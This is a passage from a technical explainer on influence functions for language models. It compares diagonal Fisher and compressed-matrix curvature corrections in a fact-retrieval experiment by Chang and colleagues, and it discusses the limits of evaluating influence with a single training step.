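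Σⱼ g_test,ⱼ g_train,ⱼ / Vⱼ,

which is the diagonal influence score with V in place of the Hessian's diagonal. *Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators* (2024) describes the similar estimate in Adam as an empirical Fisher approximation to the diagonal of the true Fisher. V is a rough version even of that. Optimisers square the average gradient of a batch instead of averaging the squares for each example. Adafactor, the optimiser that Chang and colleagues used, also typically stores only row and column averages for each weight matrix.

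They searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for evidence supporting 5,415 facts, using gradients from every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model except the token embeddings. They measured how highly each method ranked the sentences that state each fact. They also took one training step on each of the top ten sentences and recorded the average increase in the probability of the correct answer. All the methods in the table use normalised gradients.

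| Curvature correction | Reciprocal rank | Increase in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.266 | 0.65 |
| Diagonal only | 0.300 | 0.71 |
| Compressed matrix only | 0.290 | 0.85 |
| Both | 0.295 | 0.87 |
| Both, with queries mixed in | 0.365 | 0.90 |

The diagonal was slightly better than the compressed matrix at finding sentences that state the fact. It was clearly worse at finding sentences that change the model's answer, where it gained 0.06 points over no correction and the compressed matrix gained 0.20. Adding the diagonal to the compressed matrix brought almost no further improvement. The off-diagonal entries therefore seem to contain information about influence that the diagonal lacks, even after heavy compression.

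The evidence is limited because one additional training step is very different from retraining without an example. The step follows the example's gradient, rescaled by the optimiser, and does not apply the inverse Hessian. A score could therefore predict the effect of the step well but the effect of removing the example poorly. Chang and colleagues suggest that their corrections help mainly by reducing noise.

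No published experiment appears to isolate an entry-wise diagonal Fisher in last-layer influence and compare it with the full matrix or with retraining. TrackStar's gradients include many layers, and Sindlinger and colleagues excluded the output layer from every method and left out the division by √V. Such a test would be easiest in the last layer, though, because inverting the exact Hessian and refitting the layer both take little computation for a small classifier.
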